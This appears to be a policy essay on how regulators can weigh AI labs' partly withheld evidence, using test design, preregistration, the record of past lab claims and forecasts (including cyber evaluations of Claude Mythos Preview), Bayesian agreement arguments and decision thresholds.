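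In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Here the omission made progress look slower, so a regulator can't assume that a lab's choices always exaggerate it.

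The lab also filtered the evidence in METR's own work on the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose the redactions.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical, noting that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and that METR has close ties to the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the finding seriously despite the redactions, because it is consistent with what the labs have said and with the progress everyone can see. The visible progress is the better reason, since consistency with the labs' statements adds little when the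 evidence came from one of them.

### Taking the choice away from the lab

A regulator can learn more from a lab's tests by requiring stronger evidence before she acts. In the example above, the lab designs a test that leaves her exactly at her threshold. If she announces a higher threshold and keeps to it, the lab has to design a better test.

| Estimate at which she will act | False positives the lab can afford | How often she acts | Her mistakes in 1,000 cases |
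|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 in 7 | 60% | 300 |
| 75% | 1 in 7 | 40% | 100 |
| 90% | 1 in 21 | 33% | 33 |

The regulator would have to write the 90 per cent threshold into a rule, because otherwise she would be tempted to act when a result left her 60 per cent sure of a danger. But under this policy, she will miss every real danger if nobody knows how to build a test good enough to make her 90 per cent sure.

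Ideally, the regulator or someone she appoints would choose the tests. She has no reason to want a lenient one, and if she keeps the questions secret, the lab can't train its models on them. But the lab usually knows more about which tests distinguish a real capability from a lucky pass. She can reduce this disadvantage by requiring the lab to run each proposed test on older models that clearly lack the capability. If those models pass 3 times in 7, a pass is weak evidence of the capability.

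The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed framework for legislation would require large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would rate and assign evaluators so that companies can't pick the most lenient one.

The other remedy is preregistration, which medical journals use. Before running a test, the lab would register what it will measure, on which model, how many attempts it will allow, what counts as a pass and how it will analyse the data. Afterwards it would report every registered result to the regulator. In the ten-test example, this would restore the likelihood ratio of a single planned test to 8. Cotra's complaint that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk applies here, because a lab can't register a test until it has said what result would count against its claim.

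Registration doesn't stop a lab from choosing a lenient test, but the regulator can read the design and discount the result accordingly. Registration may not need to include a duty to publish. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the speaker may withhold a result, provided that the listener knows which test the speaker ran and can verify whatever is reported. The listener would then treat a missing result as a bad one.

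Labs could undermine a register of AI tests by rehearsing the tests first. A drug company can't easily run a secret trial on thousands of patients, but a lab can try a test on an internal model overnight and register it only if the model passes. The register would therefore need a record of the tests the lab had already run, either from automatic logs that its staff can't edit or from evaluators embedded in the company.

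## How have lab claims fared once outsiders could check them?

Regulators can also judge a lab's next claim by how its earlier ones turned out. The most complete recent record is for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company said the model was too good at hacking for general release, but withheld details of more than 99 per cent of the software flaws it had found. Over the next eight months, a government institute, independent analysts, security firms and the people who maintain the software each checked part of the claim.

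### What Anthropic claimed and withheld

Finding a software flaw means spotting a mistake in the code, while exploiting it is the separate skill of building an attack that uses the mistake, for example to take control of the machine. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed a large advance in both, writing that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user told it to.

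Their clearest evidence on exploitation came from the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had turned a set of known flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When they reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws it rated high or critical in severity, and described one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security.

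Maintainers had not yet patched most of these flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. The researchers admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". To partly address this, they published hashes, which are short codes computed from the withheld documents. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its code to confirm that the document hasn't changed, but a matching code doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious.

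Anthropic promised to open these documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw, but it was slow to do so. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report from the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted more than 150 findings that had passed their deadlines by late July without an update. Anthropic updated its public ledger about a month later.

### What the UK's testers found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had access to Mythos Preview and chose its own tests. It published its first results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

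AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The gap was smaller than being first to finish suggests, because Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt.

The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already entered.

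In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The first version had never finished "Cooling Tower". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI has since built harder targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models named in the title broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the result.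 The result is not direct evidence about Mythos Preview, but a regulator who relied on the April caveat about weak defences would have been out of date by the end of the year.

### Two estimates of the same jump

AISI's results show what the model could do, but not whether it was a leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead.

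Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But they had also begun to search much harder, partly because Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI credited Mythos Preview mainly with raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter.

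A month earlier, Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* had reached a far more sceptical answer from public data. It put the model 0.75 months ahead of trend on hacking, and 2.6 months ahead at the optimistic end. Much of the difference arose because Point Estimate had AISI's results only for the weaker, earlier version of the model and put most weight on CyberGym, a benchmark where Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8. Epoch AI judged that CyberGym could no longer separate the best models because they were already close to its maximum score. Newer and harder benchmarks did separate them.

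Point Estimate's figure was a fair reading of the evidence available in early May, but within weeks it was too low. Before relying on an outside check, a regulator should ask which version of the model the evaluator had and whether the test was hard enough to reveal a large gain.

### What users and maintainers found

The best-known sceptical report came from Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, in *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). Someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it over about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him the results, which listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours' work, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model "was primarily marketing".

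Epoch AI considers curl an unusually hard case because earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes. But SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 more flaws after a community effort to find them. The Mythos Preview scan had reported at most one of those 18.

Other users were more impressed. Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, against its usual five to ten a month, with a false-alarm rate of about 30 per cent (Axios, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*). The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). But XBOW also found that GPT-5.5, given more time, often did as well for less money.

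Mozilla may offer the strongest evidence of a gain in finding flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. These figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the programme that gave selected organisations early access. Anthropic gives no figures for how much effort Mozilla put into searching with each model.

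Anthropic's claims about severity have held up worst. In April, its researchers reported that contractors who reviewed 198 findings agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89 per cent of the time. In May, Anthropic reported a review, done almost entirely by outside firms, of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. The reviewers judged 90.6 per cent of them to be real flaws, but only 62.4 per cent to be high or critical. By September, maintainers had rated some of the findings themselves. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared their ratings with Claude's and found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and maintainers 51.3 per cent.

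These groups of findings differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Maintainers may also prefer to think their own software is safe, and VulnCheck sells a rival source of information about flaws. Even so, the more independent the raters were of Anthropic, the lower their ratings were.

Most of the software flaws that Anthropic's models have flagged remain unreviewed. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 37,966 candidate flaws from Mythos Preview and other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 per cent valid, but Anthropic counts a flaw as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. Maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws.

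The security expert Bruce Schneier found the small number of patches suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post about an earlier update, he objected that the company "just says 'trust us'". His complaint about secrecy is fair, but slow patching is weak evidence that the flaws aren't real. By late May, Stenberg's project was receiving more than one security report a day, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

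### Discounting everything until somebody checks

Soon after the April announcement, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argued that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until they can independently verify them. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he pointed out that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 serious flaws. He also cited an experiment in which small, cheap models recognised a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. He suggested that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks.

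AISI's simulations and Epoch AI's review both show that he was wrong about exploitation. His doubts about finding flaws have held up better, though the small-model experiment was weaker evidence than he thought. A reader pointed out under his post that the researchers had given the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints, so the models never had to search for it.

Nobody can yet judge the claim that the model was too dangerous to release. By late July, according to Garrity, attackers had exploited only one of the 126 published flaws that came from Anthropic's findings. This could be because Anthropic exaggerated the danger or because restricting the model worked.

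Newport's rule causes little delay for a government that has a body like AISI, which published its first results within the month. A regulator without one would have waited until June for Epoch AI's review, and until then would have given no weight to a claim about exploitation that was largely true.

### Earlier reports of what models could do

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared misuse. The company released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell found that people gave the full model's writing an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI had described GPT-2's abilities accurately, but the harm it warned about did not appear in those nine months. The delay can't fully explain this, because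 two computer science graduates published their own copy of the model in August.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored more than 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which other models scored below 2 per cent. Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark with OpenAI's funding, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 per cent. OpenAI had tested a version with more computing power, and possibly on a different selection of problems. Its score may have been accurate for that set-up, but it was misleading about the product people could use. With Mythos Preview, evaluators first saw a weaker version than the one partners received, so the error was in the opposite direction.

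In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Weil deleted the post. Outsiders could check the claim quickly because everything they needed was public. The episode soon became outdated as a guide to what AI could do, because in January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved another Erdős problem more or less by itself.

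### Forecasts that have come due

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and that within twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry, the forecast clearly failed. It also failed on the narrowest reading, which covers only Anthropic, since Redwood Research found that the company as a whole had not reached 90 per cent. The twelve-month forecast is harder to call wrong, because Amodei said only that it "may" happen.

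Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI and the carmaker Tesla, said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. It had none in service at the end of 2020, and it began a small paid service only in June 2025. In March 2024, he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". No agreed test exists for that, but in January 2026 Musk forecast the same milestone for the end of that year or for 2027, which implies that he thought AI had not yet reached it.

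Altman did better with a June 2025 essay, in which he said that 2026 would probably bring systems able to work out "novel insights". The phrase is loose, but AI's solution to the Erdős problem in January 2026 arguably fits it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic employee worked out with Claude and announced in November 2026 fits it on any reasonable reading.

OpenAI's target of an automated research intern is the hardest to score, because neither of the two descriptions below includes a test for meeting it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) gives the goal as an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, describes it as an "intern-level research assistant".

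On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an AI intern "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) offers a good deal of supporting data. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. But effort does not always produce useful results, and an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. People also had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

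The definition allows for human direction, so those interventions don't contradict the claim. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. OpenAI probably met the target in some sense, but without a test fixed in October 2025, a regulator can't tell how far OpenAI fitted the definition to the result.

### When outsiders expected too little

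Independent forecasters have made large errors too, often by underestimating the pace of progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, put the chance at 2.3 per cent, and AI specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

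AISI's own estimates also fell behind actual progress. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026, it cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. AISI presented these figures as descriptions of past progress rather than predictions, but an official who used them to plan for 2026 would have underestimated progress. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI could no longer tell from those tests how far ahead of the trend the model was.

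Outsiders sometimes overestimate what AI can do. Before METR's trial of AI coding tools in early 2025, experts in economics and machine learning predicted that the tools would cut developers' working time by nearly 40 per cent, but developers took longer when they used them.

### How often the claims failed

| Kind | Claim | Date | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | GPT-2 writes convincing text | Feb 2019 | Cornell survey | True |
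| Report | o3 scores over 25% on FrontierMath | Dec 2024 | Epoch AI, on the public version | About 10%, so overstated |
| Report | GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Oct 2025 | Thomas Bloom | False |
| Report | Mythos Preview is far better at exploiting flaws | Apr 2026 | AISI and Epoch AI | True |
| Report | Mythos Preview is far better at finding serious flaws | Apr 2026 | Epoch AI, users and maintainers | Most reviewed flaws real, severity overstated, gain unclear |
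| Forecast | A million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Apr 2019 | Tesla's service | Missed |
| Forecast | AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 | Mar 2024 | Musk's later date | Missed |
| Forecast | AI writes 90% of code by Sept 2025 | Mar 2025 | Redwood Research | Missed |
| Forecast | AI produces novel insights in 2026 | June 2025 | Mathematical proofs | Met |
| Forecast | Automated research intern by Sept 2026 | Oct 2025 | None | Can't be scored |

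One of the five reports was false, and two more were exaggerated. Three of the four forecasts that can be scored failed, all by predicting events too soon. These numbers are too small to support a precise failure rate. If the cases were a random sample, one failure in five would be consistent with a true rate from about 1 to 72 per cent, and three in four with a rate from 19 to 99 per cent.

These cases are also not a random sample. Cases often become famous because somebody disputed them, while a benchmark score that outsiders reproduce attracts little attention. Claims about internal models that outsiders never test are missing. Musk made two of the three failed forecasts, and one of those was about cars. Forecasts with the earliest dates can also be scored first, and those are the ones most likely to be too early. If a lab leader predicts ten milestones, one for each of the next ten years,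 only the first two can be scored after two years.

Nobody seems to have scored lab leaders' forecasts systematically. The closest substitute is 80,000 Hours' informal judgment that these leaders are well informed but too optimistic. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and over a third of all the predictions put the event 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Most of those forecasters had no private information about unreleased models, so the study is weak evidence about people who do.

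Forecasts that usually fail can also be informative. Suppose a sceptical regulator would have given each of the four predicted outcomes a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, before hearing the forecast. If one in four came true, the odds after hearing it should have been 1 to 3, which implies a likelihood ratio of 3.

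## When should evidence that outsiders cannot see still change a regulator's estimate?

In principle, a regulator could learn everything useful from a lab's evidence without seeing it. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. So two honest people who share a prior and reason by Bayes' rule can't knowingly disagree, even if they have seen different evidence. This is the best argument for deferring to a lab that keeps its evidence secret.

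### How an estimate can stand in for evidence

Aumann's theorem does not explain how two people would come to agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) described one way in *We Can't Disagree Forever*. The two people take turns stating a probability, and each revises their own after hearing the other's. If each could have learned only finitely many things, they always end up with the same estimate.

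Suppose a lab and a regulator both start by giving a capability a 10 per cent chance of arriving within a year, or odds of 1:9. The lab then runs private tests with a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises its estimate to 50 per cent. The regulator studies the supply of chips and finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of one-third, which cuts her estimate to just under 4 per cent. When the lab tells her its estimate is 50 per cent, she can work out that its evidence must have a ratio of 9. She multiplies her own odds of 1:27 by 9 and answers "25 per cent". The lab works backwards from her answer in the same way and also moves to 25 per cent. They would have reached the same figure if they had shared their evidence.

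Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, call a person's opinion a "powerful summary of everything that person knows". Sometimes, though, exchanging opinions reveals nothing. Suppose a lab's new training method works on only one of two kinds of chip, the lab knows which, and only the regulator knows which kind the lab will be able to buy. Each gives the method an even chance, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate, although together they could settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare coincidences, and that one exchange of estimates almost always gives the same answer as sharing the evidence. They also construct conversations in which both sides repeat conflicting estimates many times before suddenly agreeing, so a lab that repeats its estimate after hearing objections isn't necessarily ignoring them.

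### Where the argument fails for labs

The theorem assumes that both sides state their true estimates, and a lab with shares to sell has reasons not to. But the argument can fail even if the lab is honest, because people who already expect powerful AI soon are more likely to work there. Suppose the regulator's prior is 10 per cent, while the lab's staff started at 30 per cent and moved to 50 after seeing their evidence. That evidence has a likelihood ratio of only 2.3, which should raise the regulator's estimate to 21 per cent. If she wrongly assumes that the staff shared her prior, she will move to 50.

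Overlapping evidence causes a similar mistake. Suppose the lab's ratio of 9 combines a ratio of 3 from an internal test and a ratio of 3 from a public incident. If the regulator has already taken the incident into account, she should multiply her odds by only 3.

A lab could prevent both mistakes by stating two probabilities, one for what it believes now and one for what it believed just before it saw its private evidence. Dividing the current odds by the earlier odds gives the weight of that evidence, and the lab doesn't have to reveal its methods. Lab leaders seldom give even one probability. Amodei, for example, said that a swarm of agents "could" take over the internet. Regulators don't usually publish their estimates either, so the exchange that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe rarely begins.

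### Would the lab have said it anyway?

Without those conditions, a regulator has to judge a lab's statement like any other evidence. The most useful question is how likely the lab would be to make the same statement if it were false.

Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a capability is imminent at 10 per cent, and two labs would each say "imminent" 90 per cent of the time when that was true. When it was false, the talkative lab would still say so 60 per cent of the time, and the cautious lab 10 per cent. The talkative lab's statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises her estimate to 14 per cent, while the cautious lab's has a ratio of 9 and raises it to 50 per cent. In 1,000 such cases, the capability would be imminent in 100, and each lab would say so in 90 of them. The talkative lab would also raise 540 false alarms, and the cautious lab 90.

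The talkative lab's silence would be more informative than its forecast of "imminent". The lab stays silent 10 per cent of the time when the capability is near and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of a quarter and would lower the regulator's estimate to under 3 per cent.

The measured record of false alarms is too short to supply these percentages, so the regulator has to estimate them. She can start by checking what the lab said before it had its current evidence. If a chief executive has promised AGI "in two years" for the last five years, he would probably have promised it this year whatever his company's tests showed. A change in a forecast is more informative, because a constant optimistic bias affects the old and new forecasts equally. Hassabis shortened his forecast during 2026 from about five years to two or three, and that change is better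 evidence than either figure alone, though public news may explain much of it.

### A report that changed people's minds

In November 2026, many forecasters revised their estimates because of evidence they could not see. METR's main estimate, in a heavily redacted report on Anthropic, was that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

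In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe how METR's report changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. They calculate that AI alone must be making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a figure that high by November. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50 per cent. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. After the report, all the forecasters thought this would probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slowed down. They had other reasons for the change, but METR's report was the largest.

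In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asked why anyone had needed METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. He had argued in an earlier post on the report that people with inside information had long been telling everyone that this information pointed to short timelines.

But METR was more credible because it had not expected this result. Mowshowitz himself notes that its team had not foreseen substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lab leaders had been forecasting rapid progress, so they would probably have reported it on weaker evidence. Mowshowitz is right on the narrower point that the labs' statements deserved some weight, since even a ratio of 1.5 is more than 1. People who had given those statements no weight had further to move in November.

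A regulator who discounted Anthropic's statements as hype would also have made a mistake in the other direction. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes Anthropic's share-sale filing, in which the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, and she concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR used private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's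 early warning threshold.

### How far ahead insiders can see

Even an honest lab can pass on only what it knows, and insiders may know less than outsiders imagine. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, tried to estimate insiders' advantage. He compared a job at a leading AI company, with access to its secrets, to a crystal ball that showed him what he would otherwise learn a few months later. His median guess was that the job would be as useful as seeing 2.5 months ahead, and the AI company staff he asked gave a similar median. He was not very sure of the figure and wanted someone to run a proper survey.

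Shlegeris's main reason is that companies now tend to release models soon after training and testing them, because competition forces them to. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about 7 months before it released the model. It kept the advance behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about 10 months. Shlegeris doubts that a company could wait that long now. He also thinks that few technical secrets matter much, since open-weight models are not far behind closed ones.

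Insiders can be wrong too, because they mostly know one company's secrets and have to wait for news of its rivals, and some companies keep information from their own staff. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most people at American labs had expected.

The figure of 2.5 months needs adjustment for regulators. Shlegeris regularly hears rumours and talks to lab researchers, so an official without those contacts would gain more than he would from inside access. However, he was measuring how much the information would help make AI safe, and most of the benefit came from learning how labs train models to behave and how they handle problems. He thinks insiders no longer learn about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders. On capability alone, their lead over someone as well connected as him may be shorter than 2.5 months.

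The gap may also widen. If one lab's AI speeds up its research enough to give it a secure lead, the lab will be under less pressure to release its best models and can keep them for its own use. Outsiders may hear less gossip, and faster progress means they miss more in each month they are behind. Mowshowitz reports an early sign of this. From public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Recent internal models rule that out, and including them raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

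### Which claims gain most from inside knowledge

An insider's short lead is most valuable for claims about the near future. Suppose a regulator thinks a capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 36 months, and an insider can see exactly 2.5 months ahead. There is a 93 per cent chance that the capability will arrive too late for the insider to see it yet.

| Claim | Regulator's estimate | Insider's estimate after seeing nothing |
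|---|---|---|
| It will arrive within 3 months | 8% | 1.5% |
| It will arrive within 30 months | 83% | 82% |

If the insider sees the capability coming, the three-month and thirty-month estimates both rise to 100 per cent. But most of the time, inside knowledge nearly settles the three-month question and hardly affects the thirty-month one. Regulators should therefore defer most to insiders about what internal models can do now and about the next few months, and least about dates several years away, where insiders and outsiders are extrapolating from mostly the same facts.

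Evidence about the pace of a lab's research should still change a regulator's estimate when outsiders cannot see it, because a small difference in the rate of acceleration can shift a distant date by years. That is why METR's report changed forecasts so much, even though it described the present. A regulator who can ask a lab only one question about the distant future should therefore ask how fast its research is going today, and estimate the date herself.

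### Where a prior can come from

A regulator also needs an estimate to start from. The largest regular source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked when AGI would arrive, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system had to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

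The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Multiplying 80 per cent by 25 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent overall chance by 2039. Anyone who quotes 2050 as the panel's expected date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that it won't happen this century.

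| Forecasters | When they answered | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, by the definition above | About 20% by 2039 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |

These milestones differ, but not by enough to explain the whole gap. Mowshowitz, who expects very rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent.

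Expert panels have recently underestimated AI progress. In April, LEAP's median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR announced that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and lab leaders overestimated it only slightly. Interpreting the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

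The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd's comparison is informal, and his rule comes from forecasts of events months away. Nothing shows that tripling a lab's stated time would work for a forecast about 2029. He also points out that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A regulator might therefore move a panel's dates for technical abilities earlier without changing its estimates of economic effects.

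The choice between superforecasters and specialists probably matters less. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while AI systems are cheaper and now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to less ordinary questions, such as what would happen if a government blocked a model. Labs also make the general-purpose models, so a regulator who asks one about its maker's forecast is not getting a fully independent opinion.

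The regulator's prior, whatever its source, should predate the claim she is judging. The AI Futures Project's November forecast already includes METR's report, so she should use the August forecast as her prior when assessing that report. Public trends need similar care, because an independent calculation can still rest on data that is not independent of the lab. For example, Lifland and colleagues projected a superhuman researcher in late 2027 by extrapolating a graph of the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated, and the data points in that graph are not independent of Anthropic.

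### From an estimate to a decision

A regulator can act on a forecast without knowing whether it is true, provided it is probable enough to justify the measure being considered. If a measure costs C and would avert a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. For a measure that costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, that threshold is 5 per cent. If the measure would work only half the time, the threshold doubles to 10 per cent.

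The talkative lab's statement raised the regulator's estimate from 10 per cent to 14, so it matters only for measures with thresholds between those figures. She should already have taken the measure with the 5 per cent threshold. A measure with a 30 per cent threshold is still not justified, because moving from odds of 1:9 to odds of 3:7 takes a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. The cautious lab's statement, which raised her estimate to 50 per cent, would justify it.

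This table shows how strong the evidence has to be, for three priors and three illustrative thresholds.

| Prior | Ratio needed at a 5% threshold | At a 30% threshold | At a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 42 | 149 |
| 10% | None, act already | 3.9 | 13.5 |
| 25% | None, act already | 1.3 | 4.5 |

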